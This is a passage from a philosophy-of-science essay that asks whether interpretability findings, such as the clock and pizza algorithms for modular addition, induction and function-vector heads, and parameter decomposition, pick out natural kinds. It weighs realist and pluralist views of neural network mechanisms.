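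Taylor instead looks at whether the coarse similarities feature in successful predictions. His example is a computational model of how people combine concepts, which assumes that concepts of every sort can combine. But to predict that people will think of a pet bird as living in a cage, the model needs exemplars, because neither pets nor birds typically live in cages. To predict that people will take a "cactus fish" to be prickly, it needs the prototype of a cactus. The model therefore assumes the property that all concepts share, but its specific predictions come from narrower properties. Taylor concludes that it is indeterminate, rather than merely unknown, whether concepts are a natural kind, and he thinks that this could change if psychology does.

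This test makes whether a category counts as a kind depend partly on what psychologists have done with it so far. A realist should probably reject that, since a category could support good predictions that nobody has made yet. But the test is useful if we ask instead which predictions a category would support. Neural networks suit this version of the test because researchers can train hundreds of them on one task and check the predictions.

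### Adding numbers on a clock face

The best-studied case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around after reaching some limit, as hours do on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually got nearly all of the others right. They then worked out its algorithm from its weights and activations.

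The network represents each number $a$ by an angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. At frequency 1, the numbers from 0 to 112 sit in order around a circle, like the hours on a clock. At frequency 14, adding 1 to a number moves it 14 places around the circle.

1. The network converts the inputs $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of $wa$ and $wb$.
2. It combines them to obtain the sine and cosine of the summed angle. For the cosine, it uses the identity $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$.
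3. It gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct sum.
4. It adds up these scores over several frequencies.

The last step matters because with a single frequency the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. A different wrong answer comes second at another frequency, so the right answer stands out when the scores are added together.

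This network used five frequencies, and the sum of five cosine waves accounted for 95% of the variance in its output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed all the other frequencies from the output, the network's error fell by 70%, but removing any one of the five made the error much larger.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the clock and asked whether networks always find it. They trained two designs of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had normal, learned attention, like the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. The other had fixed attention that always weighted the two numbers equally. The difference matters because step 2 of the clock requires the network to multiply its inputs together, and attention makes that multiplication possible.

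The network with fixed attention learned a different method, which Zhong and colleagues called the pizza algorithm. It places the two numbers on a circle, as the clock does, and then takes their midpoint. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 3 and 4 lies in the direction of 3.5. So does the midpoint of 1 and 6, which have the same sum. The midpoint of 9 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, and 9 + 10 is also 7 modulo 12. All the pairs that sum to 7 modulo 12 therefore have midpoints on a single line through the centre, and each answer has its own line. The network has to find which line the midpoint is nearest to, which is the same as finding which pair of opposite pizza slices it is in. To treat opposite slices as the same, it needs absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute easily, instead of multiplication.

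The two algorithms give an answer $c$ these scores at each frequency:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } |\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the pizza's score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If two numbers are close together on the circle, their midpoint is near the rim and the factor is close to 1. If they are nearly opposite, the midpoint is near the centre, where the slices are narrow and hard to tell apart.

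For example, take modulus 12 and frequency 1, so that $w$ is 30 degrees:

| Pair | Clock's score for 7 | Pizza's score for 7 | Clock's lead over the next-best answer | Pizza's lead over the next-best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.134 | 0.129 |
| 1 and 6 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.134 | 0.035 |

Both algorithms get both sums right, but the pizza algorithm scores the correct answer above the others by a much smaller margin for 1 and 6. For 1 and 7, which are exactly opposite, the factor is zero, so the pizza algorithm gives every answer the same score.

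Extra frequencies partly compensate for this. At frequency 5, the pizza's scores for the two pairs swap, so 3 and 4 get 0.26 while 1 and 6 get 0.97. A pizza network that used frequencies 1 and 5 would give 7 a total score of 1.22 for either pair, but 1.41 for 2 and 5, which also sum to 7. A clock network with the same frequencies would give 7 a score of 2 for all three pairs.

Zhong and colleagues had several kinds of evidence that their two networks worked differently. When they left the fixed-attention network with only one of its circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its outputs, and the clock formula explained about 75%. The network then answered only 32.8% of sums correctly, and none when the two numbers were certain distances apart. With three circles, it answered 91.4% correctly. The learned-attention network's accuracy did not depend on the distance between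 the numbers.

They also defined two measures for sorting networks automatically:

- Gradient symmetricity is how similarly the output scores respond to small changes in the representations of the two inputs. It was 99% for the fixed-attention network and 33% for the other.
- Distance irrelevance is how little the score for the correct answer depends on the distance between the inputs. It was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the other.

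There is a range between these two examples. Zhong and colleagues trained networks with different mixtures of fixed and learned attention, and found that the networks shifted from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as the share of learned attention rose. They suggest that some networks in between use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that mastered the task had representations circular enough to count as either algorithm.

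The pizza type is itself the result of lumping. Zhong and colleagues prove that the extra factor must appear whenever a function combines the sines and cosines of the two inputs linearly and treats the inputs alike. They therefore define the pizza by its pattern of outputs, not by the circuit that produces it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues had checked one step, in which the MLP layer doubles the midpoint's angle, only by running every possible input through the layer. It then looks inside the layer and argues that the layer performs a form of numerical integration. A researcher who cared about this step could divide pizza networks further by how they double the angle.

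### One algorithm or two

The clock and the pizza can both add perfectly, so a lumper can treat the extra factor as an implementation detail. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) take this view in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They compare the two to versions of breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a graph, which programmers can write with a queue or a linked list.

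Their abstract algorithm is an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The number 7 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. We can therefore add modulo 12 by adding modulo 3 and modulo 4 separately and finding the one number that fits both results. A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, but McCracken and colleagues found that each neuron responds to a group of answers close together on the circle for its frequency. The groups for different frequencies overlap at the right answer, much as only 7 fits both remainders.

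They tested this on transformers with fixed attention, transformers with learned attention, and networks made only of MLP layers, all with one to four layers. The networks mostly kept their accuracy when their neurons were replaced with simple combinations of sine waves. The theory also implies that a network needs only about as many frequencies as the logarithm of the modulus, and the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically in all three types. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, all three types favoured frequencies that correspond to exact remainders. None of these results depends on whether a network is a clock or a pizza, so the abstract algorithm does better on Taylor's test than concepts did.

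Networks grouped as one type can still differ in how many frequencies they use. A network with a single MLP layer and no learned representation of its inputs uses every available frequency, 29 of them for modulus 59, instead of a handful. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a layer or a learned representation sharply reduces the number, but they don't know why. A splitter could reasonably count these as two types as well.

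Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the clock networks use the clock algorithm. They downloaded the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and looked at the inputs to the first layer of neurons, grouped by frequency. In both the supposed clock network and the pizza network, these inputs formed a filled disc, the shape that averaging produces. They should have formed a circle if the network had already added the angles by that point. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the inputs' variation. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

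If this is right, part of the original split was a mistake about what happens inside one of the networks. Correcting it did not require anyone to specify a purpose, which supports the realist.

But the fixed-attention and learned-attention designs are not identical. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four designs, according to the paper's appendix, and compared them using a statistic that is zero when two distributions are the same. When they compared the inputs to which neurons respond most strongly, fixed and learned attention were only 0.034 apart. The two MLP designs, one of which adds the two representations while the other keeps them separate, were 0.289 apart on the same measure. On gradient symmetricity, however, fixed and learned attention were 0.775 apart, which the paper's table labels a very strong difference. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's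 statement that they are "very close to each other under all metrics". A few neurons in the learned-attention networks do respond to the sum of the angles, because attention performs a weak form of multiplication, and this probably explains the difference.

Networks of the two designs have nearly the same first-layer geometry but respond differently to small changes in their inputs. This resembles the stalemate between Machery and Weiskopf, except that the data are much better. Someone who wants to know the shape of the representations will probably group the two designs together, while someone who wants to know how small input changes affect the outputs has good reason to separate them.

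Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also group the MLP design that keeps its two inputs separate with the others, even though it differs strongly from them on every measure. Its first layer forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. They observe that a disc is a flattened torus and conclude that all four designs compute the same map from a torus to a circle. This description may be too coarse to be informative. Placing each of two numbers on its own circle already gives a torus, and the possible sums form a circle. Any network that starts from circular representations and adds correctly will in some sense compute this map, so we learn little from finding it in a new network that we didn't already know from the network's accuracy.

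Lumping can also bring together circuits for different tasks. Earlier researchers found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use all frequencies, which suggested that they worked differently from networks trained to add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this was an artefact of analysing multiplication with waves suited to addition. With waves suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. Like the disc in the clock network, this is a discovery about the networks. Whether the circuits for both tasks belong to a single type, "adds angles", depends on whether the type includes what the angles stand for.

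### Token-level and concept-level induction

The same choice arises for the token-level and concept-level induction heads that Feucht and colleagues distinguished. A long word may take up several tokens, so copying a token can differ from copying a whole word. The models that began to paraphrase after their token-level heads were ablated kept much of the meaning, so other parts of the model must have carried it.

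This dissociation resembles the one between memory for facts and memory for skills, and the splitting rule would treat it the same way. A lumper can reply that heads of both types find relevant material earlier in the text and copy it forward, which is what people originally meant by induction. The split does better on Taylor's test because it predicts how a model's copying will change when researchers remove only one type. To defend the broader category, a lumper would have to find something true of both types that doesn't follow from calling them copying heads, such as forming at the same point in training.

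### Real kinds at more than one grain

A realist does not have to choose between the classifications in these disputes. Chlorine is a good candidate for a natural kind, and so is the isotope chlorine-35. A chemist predicting a reaction usually needs only the element, while a physicist predicting the mass of an atom needs the isotope. Their purposes determine which category they use, but not whether their predictions come true. In the same way, the approximate remainder algorithm and the pizza could both be real kinds, with the second nested inside the first. The broader kind supports predictions about how many frequencies a network will use, and the narrower kind supports predictions about which sums it will get wrong if researchers remove some of its circles. Onishi and Serpico note that Khalidi, in his earlier work, likewise accepted different natural kinds in different domains of inquiry.

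This reply is good, but a realist who gives it concedes much of Craver's point. Suppose the two all-knowing researchers from the earlier thought experiment disagree over whether a fixed-attention network and a learned-attention network contain the same type of circuit. On the realist's view, neither is wrong until they say which grain they mean. The question of whether the circuits are the same type is then incomplete, and its answer depends on explanatory interests. The rule about splitting and lumping doesn't determine which grain to use, because it applies at every grain and gives different answers at different grains.

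The realist also has to show that not every possible description defines a separate kind. The results on modular addition are fairly encouraging. Grouping networks by the sixth decimal place of a weight would support no useful predictions about other networks, and describing them only as maps from a torus to a circle supports hardly any beyond the fact that they can add. Only a few of the descriptions in between have led to predictions that researchers could test on new networks. If other tasks are similar, people will choose the level of detail from a short list that the networks determine. Modular addition is an unusually tidy task, though, and nobody has produced a comparable list for a language model.

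## Deciding whether the circuit or its training history defines the kind

Researchers who agree on a level of detail may still disagree about which cause to describe at that level. Boyd's account ties a kind to the mechanism behind its properties, but Craver's third objection is that clusters of properties and mechanisms don't correspond one to one. Onishi and Serpico mention two infections that illustrate this. People acquire HIV through sex or by sharing syringes, but the infection then works the same way and causes the same cluster of symptoms. In late (tertiary) syphilis, by contrast, the same infection can damage the heart in one patient and the brain in another.

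The process that caused a condition is its etiological mechanism, and the process that now produces its symptoms is its constitutive mechanism. If we classify by etiology, we split HIV infection by route of transmission and group all late syphilis together, and if we classify by constitution, we do the reverse. Craver thinks the choice depends on what we want to do, such as prevent a disease or treat it. Someone who runs a needle exchange has a reason to separate the routes of HIV infection, but a doctor choosing a drug usually doesn't.

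For a neural network, the etiological mechanism is training, which includes the initial weights, the training text and a long series of small updates. The constitutive mechanism is the circuit that produces the behaviour now. The two classify some cases differently:

| Case | Classified by present circuit | Classified by training history |
|---|---|---|
| Training produces one induction head, and an engineer writes an identical one into another network by hand | One kind | Two kinds |
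| Two models learn the same circuit from very different data | One kind | Possibly two kinds |
| Two heads in one model start as induction heads, but only one remains an induction head | Two kinds | Possibly one kind |

### How an induction head forms

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied the training history of induction heads by intervening in it. They showed small two-layer transformers two labelled handwritten characters, then repeated one of the characters and tested whether the models produced its label. They changed the labels from one sequence to the next so the models could not memorise them. For a long time the models did no better than chance at choosing between the two labels they had been shown. Their accuracy then rose abruptly to almost 100% as induction heads formed.

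To find out why the change was abrupt, the researchers fixed part of the computation at its ideal value from the start of training and let the network learn the rest, a method they call clamping. This separated three sub-circuits: the previous-token head, the second-layer head's matching, and the same head's copying of the label it has found.

When the researchers supplied the previous-token head and the matching, the network gradually learned to copy, with no sudden jump. When they supplied the previous-token head and the copying, it learned to match almost as smoothly. The abrupt change came from having to learn several sub-circuits together.

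A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the strengths of the three sub-circuits, and let the network's error be $\frac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$, which is zero when all three equal 1. Training then increases $a$ at a rate proportional to $bc(1-abc)$. If all three start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If we instead clamp $b$ and $c$ at 1, it is 0.9, about ninety times as high. Each sub-circuit is nearly useless until the others are in place, so all three improve slowly at first and then quickly.

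When Singh and colleagues used more classes of character, the network took longer to learn to match, and when they used more labels, it took longer to learn to copy. Neither change delayed the other sub-circuit. Two networks could therefore form the same circuit equally late, one because matching was hard to learn and the other because copying was. Anyone who classifies circuits by history has to decide whether these count as one origin or two, so the problem of grain also arises for training histories.

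Researchers also need some idea of the circuit before they can look for its origin. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) attempts to trace induction heads to the training examples that promote them. Its method was worse at finding those examples when it measured only whether a head matched the right token, and not whether the head copied that token. But researchers can work out an induction circuit from a finished model's weights without knowing what text the model was trained on.

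### Heads that change during training

Some attention heads start as induction heads and end up doing something else. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the prompt's task. For example, a model given the pairs "hot, cold" and "tall, short", followed by "early", has to infer that the task is to give opposites. Researchers can compute a function vector by averaging the outputs of certain heads over many such prompts. Adding this vector to the model while it processes a prompt with no useful examples often makes it give opposites anyway.

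Yin and Steinhardt gave every head in 12 language models two scores. The induction score measures prefix matching on a repeated random string. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced the head's output with its average over correct prompts, and measured how much this helped the model give the right answer. They took the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven models no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was only 5–15%. Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced the models' ability to learn a task from examples, but in models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads that weren't also function-vector heads did about as little damage as removing random heads.

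Induction heads and function-vector heads look like two constitutive kinds, but their histories are connected. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

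Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. One is that induction is an early version of the function-vector mechanism, which replaces it because it works better. The other is that function-vector heads do both jobs, and their induction scores fall only because they now divide their attention. Yin and Steinhardt favour replacement, because removing function-vector heads outside the top 2% for induction still greatly reduced performance. This seems to me weak evidence against the second conjecture. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so many of the removed heads could still have been doing some induction. The first conjecture also doesn't account for the function-vector heads that had low induction scores throughout training.

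Other induction heads change in different ways. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tested every head at ten points in the training of three models with about a billion active parameters each. All three models could do induction early, but only about a third of the heads in either the first or the final set of induction heads were in both. In one model, the two strongest early induction heads had lost nearly all their preference for the right token by the end. Some former induction heads became attention sinks, which attend to the first token regardless of the text, and no longer contributed to induction. Others became duplicate-token heads, which find the earlier occurrence of a token, and the model still relied on them for induction. The final circuit also included heads that had earlier shown little sign of induction.

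So networks show both of Craver's patterns. Some attention heads start out alike and develop differently, as in syphilis, while others end up doing the same thing despite different training histories, as in HIV.

### Has the head changed kind?

An induction head and the function-vector head it turns into could belong to one historical kind, just as a caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes belong to one species. But induction heads do not have a fixed life cycle like a butterfly's. Butterflies all begin as caterpillars, and those caterpillars become butterflies if they survive. Some induction heads stay as they are, others become sinks or duplicate-token heads, and some function-vector heads were never induction heads. We can therefore infer rather little about what a head does now from the fact that it once did induction.

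It is also unclear what persists through the change. "Layer 7, head 15" names a place in the architecture, and training can overwrite the weights there. Calling it the same head throughout is a bit like calling two successive shops at one address the same shop. On this evidence, I would say a head that has lost its induction mechanism has changed kind.

That verdict assumes a fairly narrow definition of induction. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) examines symbolic induction heads, which continue abstract patterns such as ABA whatever the tokens are, and cites earlier work that found these heads largely overlap with function-vector heads. Adding a function vector to Gemma 2-2B raised its accuracy on the ABA pattern from 1% to 86% without any examples. Accuracy with the vector was still 65% when the symbolic induction heads were switched off, and switching them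 off made no difference on the ABB pattern. The vector seems to supply much of what those heads normally compute. If so, a head that moves from induction to function vectors may have gone from copying tokens to continuing patterns, and a lumper could call both "induction".

The later type may also need splitting. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides candidate function-vector heads into writers, which support the right answer, and cancellers, which push against it. Removing the cancellers improved accuracy in all six settings tested, but these covered only two families of artificial rules. A head that was a canceller on one task could also be helpful on another.

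A head's role can even change while the head itself hardly changes. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) again trained small transformers to label characters, but this time each character kept its usual label throughout training. The models first learned to read the label from the context. Later they switched to a hybrid strategy of remembering a character's usual label and looking for that label in the context. Swapping the two labels in the context therefore changed a model's answer early in training but not later.

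The second-layer induction heads barely changed during this switch. When Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into earlier versions of the model, it behaved much as it had before, except at the very start of training. The first-layer heads did change, from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. The kind therefore stayed the same if it is defined by the second-layer head alone, but changed if it is defined by the whole two-layer circuit. More facts about training would not settle where to draw that boundary.

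### What keeps the properties together

Training resembles interbreeding, Boyd's example of a homeostatic mechanism, more than any circuit does, because it can maintain a type while the type's members are replaced. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), researchers enlarged a 3-billion-parameter model partway through training. Early enlargements disrupted its induction and function-vector scores, and further training restored them. The scores were averages over whichever heads ranked highest at the time, so the type recovered even if particular heads did not. Xu's results fit this picture, since the models could still do induction while the heads responsible for it changed.

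Training is a poor way to define a kind of circuit. The same training run maintains induction heads, previous-token heads and function-vector heads, so it doesn't explain how they differ. We could define induction heads by whatever part of training favours matching and copying, but then we would be using the circuit to pick out the relevant history. Descent works better for defining horses, because horses inherit their traits from other horses. Separately trained models inherit nothing from each other, although models fine-tuned from the same parent do inherit from that parent.

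Another option is to count both the circuit and its training history. *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* (2011) defines kinds by networks of mutually reinforcing mechanisms at several levels, with some members more central than others. Singh and colleagues' sub-circuits reinforce one another during training, since each makes the others more useful. On this view, an induction head produced by training would be a central member of its kind, and a handwritten one perhaps a marginal one. This is reasonable, but somebody still has to decide how much the missing history counts against the handwritten head.

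### Whether the defence of disease kinds carries over

In *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, Chloé de Canson defines a disease by its constitutive mechanism. Smoking can cause both lung cancer and coronary heart disease, but de Canson counts them as different diseases because different processes underlie them, namely uncontrolled cell division in the lung and reduced blood flow to the heart. The defining process must also operate throughout the disease, not only at its start. In multiple sclerosis, immune cells damage the myelin that insulates nerve fibres. This process explains the symptoms, the lesions on brain scans, the response to immunosuppressive drugs and the usual worsening over time. By the same standard, an induction phase that ended long ago is not part of what defines a function-vector head.

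De Canson defends this view against two standard objections. One is that many natural kinds have no mechanism, which leads Slater to drop the requirement that they have one. A chemical element, for example, has a certain number of protons, but the protons don't have to do anything for it to be that element. De Canson replies that diseases do have mechanisms, and that apparent exceptions aren't diseases. A broken bone, for example, is an injury. Slightly low iron with no symptoms isn't a disease either, but iron-deficiency anaemia is, because the shortage reduces haemoglobin and so deprives tissues of oxygen.

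This reply works at least as well for circuits. Stored weights are only a state, like a broken bone, but a circuit does something whenever the network runs. However, the reply doesn't cover every category researchers have named. De Canson denies that "fever of unknown origin" is a disease, because its cases share only a symptom. A group of heads that share only a high score could be like this, and the split between writers and cancellers suggests that "function-vector head" may be closer to a symptom than to a disease.

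Craver raises the other objection, that the boundary and grain of a mechanism depend on our interests. De Canson mostly leaves the boundary problem to existing theories of which parts belong to a mechanism. Those theories are of limited help with circuits, because their tests require a well-specified phenomenon first. De Canson accepts that grain depends on our interests. Doctors sometimes treat relapsing-remitting and primary-progressive multiple sclerosis as one disease and sometimes as two, depending on what they need, and an account of disease should allow this. But the world still rules out most groupings. Cardiovascular disease and multiple sclerosis can't be one disease, whatever our interests, because no single mechanism underlies both of them and nothing else.

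The same limit applies to circuits and rules out a kind made up of induction heads and attention sinks. But de Canson's concession concerns categories that nest, as the two forms of multiple sclerosis nest within the disease. Classifications by history and by present circuit overlap, but neither contains the other. "Heads that were once induction heads" includes some sinks and excludes the late recruits to the induction circuit, while "heads that do induction now" does the opposite. Boyd's account needs a separate reason to prefer one of these classifications.

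For a finished network, there is a good reason to define the kind by the circuit rather than its training history. The network's outputs depend only on its weights and input, so two identical copies behave identically, even under the same ablations, however they came to have those weights. Someone who fully understands the circuit can't predict its behavior any better by learning its history. The realist has a stronger case here than on the question of grain, because the circuit supports more predictions than the history does, regardless of anyone's preferences.

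For a network still in training, the present circuit may not be enough to define the kind. In one of Xu's models, two heads that at first strongly favoured the right token later lost that preference, while a head that had favoured it much less became one of the strongest. A researcher who wants to predict which heads will last so has a reason to group them by how they develop. Medicine avoids some of this difficulty because de Canson can list the properties that a disease's mechanism should explain, such as symptoms and prognosis. Interpretability has no standard list. Induction heads form abruptly and early, which helped to make them look like a natural kind. If researchers include that fact among the properties to be explained, Boyd's account has to bring training back in, because the finished circuit doesn't explain when it formed.

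## Looking for a decomposition fixed by the network alone

Most of the problems so far involve attention heads, which can belong to several mechanisms, take over from one another and change roles during training. Heads may be the wrong parts to classify. Engineers fix the number of heads in each layer before training starts, so we have no particular reason to expect a trained network's mechanisms to fit inside them. A realist could accept that "induction head" is a partly conventional category and still hold that every network has parts that don't depend on our explanatory interests, and that a better method would find them.

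### Carving a network at its joints

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) ask how best to carve a neural network "at its joints". The metaphor goes back to Plato, who compared good classification to cutting up an animal at its joints. It implies that the divisions exist before anyone looks for them, though pluralists reply that one thing may have several good sets of divisions.

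Sharkey and colleagues reject dividing a network into the parts its engineers built. Many neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things. Whole layers are too coarse, and some representations seem to spread across several layers. A popular alternative is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few items from a learned dictionary of features. But activations are the inputs and outputs of a network's mechanisms, so a dictionary of activations doesn't describe the mechanisms themselves. Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field lacks a satisfactory definition of a feature, and that the theory behind these dictionaries may be useful rather than true.

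Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a reason to expect networks to have natural divisions. They argue that networks already contain explanations, which researchers have to extract. A network can handle new inputs only if it has learned some of the regularities in its training data, so they take its internal computation to be a compressed account of how it gets from input to output. They call the idealised version of this account the "ur-explanation" and argue that it is unique.

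They define an explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations, layer by layer, over some distribution of inputs. This is stricter than Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score, which compared only outputs. A program that added modulo 113 by ordinary arithmetic would give the same answers as the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, but it would match none of the network's intermediate steps.

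This gives the realist something that explanations can be right or wrong about, but it doesn't yet determine how the network divides into mechanisms. A transcript of every neuron's activity would match the network perfectly but explain very little. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also want explanations to compress, though they note that compression isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. A realist still needs to say which short description is the right one.

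### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to do that. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. They treat all of a network's weights as one long vector, $\theta^*$, and look for a set of vectors of the same length that add up to it:

$$\theta^* = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$$

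Each $P$ is a parameter component, a candidate for one of the network's mechanisms. It has an entry for every weight in the network, so it can spread over many neurons, heads and layers, and two components can share a weight. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that uses neurons scattered over several layers to store the fact that the sky is blue. A single component could still hold that fact. Removing that component should change the output only when the network uses the fact.

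Infinitely many sets of vectors add up to $\theta^*$, so the method imposes three conditions:

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the network's actual weights.
- **Minimality:** on any one input, as few components as possible are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- **Simplicity:** each component uses as little computational machinery as possible.

Without simplicity, the whole network could count as a single component, since it adds up to itself and every input requires only one component. Without minimality, a researcher could list the neurons one by one as components. Without faithfulness, the components could come from a different network that happens to behave the same way.

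Braun and colleagues measure simplicity by rank. A rank-one matrix responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output, and a matrix of higher rank does several such things at once. The rank of a component is the total over all its matrices. The method starts with random components and adjusts them to reduce the sum of three penalties, one for each condition:

$$\Big\lVert \theta^* - \sum_c P_c \Big\rVert^2 \;+\; \beta\, D\big(f(x|\theta^*),\, f(x|\kappa(x))\big) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{c \text{ active on } x} S(P_c)$$

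Here $f(x|\theta^*)$ is the network's output on input $x$, $\kappa(x)$ is the sum of the components active on that input, and $D$ measures how far apart two outputs are. Ordinary training can't reduce rank directly, so $S$ is a smooth substitute for it. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, and treats a fixed number of components with the largest effects as active.

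Parameter decomposition may offer a way round Craver's argument that someone must choose a phenomenon before a mechanism can have a boundary. Almost every part of a language model contributes to its general behaviour, but parameter decomposition looks for the components the network needs on each individual input. Different inputs require different components, so the pattern of use can show where one component ends and another begins, without anyone first choosing a behaviour such as copying or identifying indirect objects.

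The approach itself assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on any one input, and that the mechanisms combine by addition. Braun and colleagues call the second assumption parameter linearity, and say that only experiments can show whether it holds in larger networks.

### Tests on toy models

Braun and colleagues tried the method on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network squeezes five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them, which is possible because few of the inputs are non-zero at once. A larger version squeezes 40 inputs into ten numbers. If, for example, only the third input is non-zero, only the weights attached to it matter, so there should be one component per input. Another network computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons and should have one component per function. The last network spreads such functions over more than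 one layer. The method found the expected components in every case, with small errors.

These successes are weaker evidence than they look, because the method worked only for a narrow range of settings. In episode 41 of the podcast AXRP, Filan asked Lee Sharkey, who has worked on every version of the method, how the team chose the number of components to keep on each input. Sharkey answered that they knew the true mechanisms of their toy models, so they could search for the number that recovered them. The tests therefore show that the right decomposition can score well on the three conditions, but not that someone who didn't know the answer would have found it.

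Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed the need to choose that number. Their version, from June 2025, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, and trains small auxiliary networks to predict how much each piece matters on each input. This prediction, the piece's causal importance $g$, runs from 0 to 1. During training the method multiplies each piece by

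$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays as it is, while a piece with an importance of 0 may stay, shrink or disappear. The network's output has to remain the same either way. Another penalty pushes all the importances towards zero, so a piece keeps a high importance only if the output suffers without it.

The random numbers matter because they test many combinations of unimportant components. Suppose somebody builds a separate component for every training input that only produces the right output for that input, then adds one more component to make the total equal the network's weights. Each input requires only one component, but the components are a lookup table and have nothing to do with how the network works. If we also switch on some of the supposedly unimportant components, they interfere and the output goes wrong. Braun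 and colleagues had already stated this stricter requirement, but they trained the components using gradient estimates, without this test.

The stochastic method recovered the known mechanisms in all the earlier toy models it was tested on, and in two harder ones where the attribution-based method had failed or worked only with great difficulty.

### A small language model

Random combinations mostly test the average case. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found that after training with random combinations alone, they could deliberately choose a combination of unimportant pieces that made the output worse than random guessing. Their adversarial version therefore includes an opponent, an optimiser that searches for the most damaging combination while the pieces are still learning. It has five penalties:

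- the error in the output when random numbers scale the unimportant pieces;
- the error when the opponent scales them;
- the total causal importance of all the pieces;
- an extra charge for pieces that are important often, so that one piece important on half of all inputs costs more than two pieces that are each important on a quarter;
- any mismatch between the sum of the pieces and the original weights.

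The method penalizes frequent use of a piece in order to separate unrelated functions. A single rank-one piece can sometimes perform two such functions, and a criterion based on rank alone would not favor splitting it.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The model is tiny compared with current commercial models, but it was not built to contain a known decomposition. They gave the method 38,912 pieces to divide among 24 weight matrices. It used about 10,000 of them, and on average 205 of those were important at each position in a text.

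With all the pieces, the model's prediction error was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the important pieces, it was 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The 205 pieces therefore leave out a good deal of what the model learned.

Some of the results favour the realist. The number of pieces the method uses barely changes with the number available, so it looks like a fact about the network. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number, the method used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them each time. (The figure of 10,000 for the main run comes from a different threshold for counting a piece as in use.) The corresponding number for dictionaries of activations grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary.

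The pieces also confirm the suspicion about heads. By the usual test, the model has one clear previous-token head, the type that induction depends on. But a single pair of pieces, one from the query matrices and one from the key matrices, directs attention to recent tokens in several heads of the same layer. Removing the interaction between the two pieces destroys this attention in every head where it was at least moderately strong. Treating the head as the unit therefore puts the mechanism's boundary in the wrong place, and discovering this mistake required no change of explanatory purpose.

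The adversarial test went less well. After 20 steps of searching, the opponent could make the model's output diverge from the original by 0.83, where zero means no difference. After 320 steps the divergence was 40, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces severely disrupt the output.

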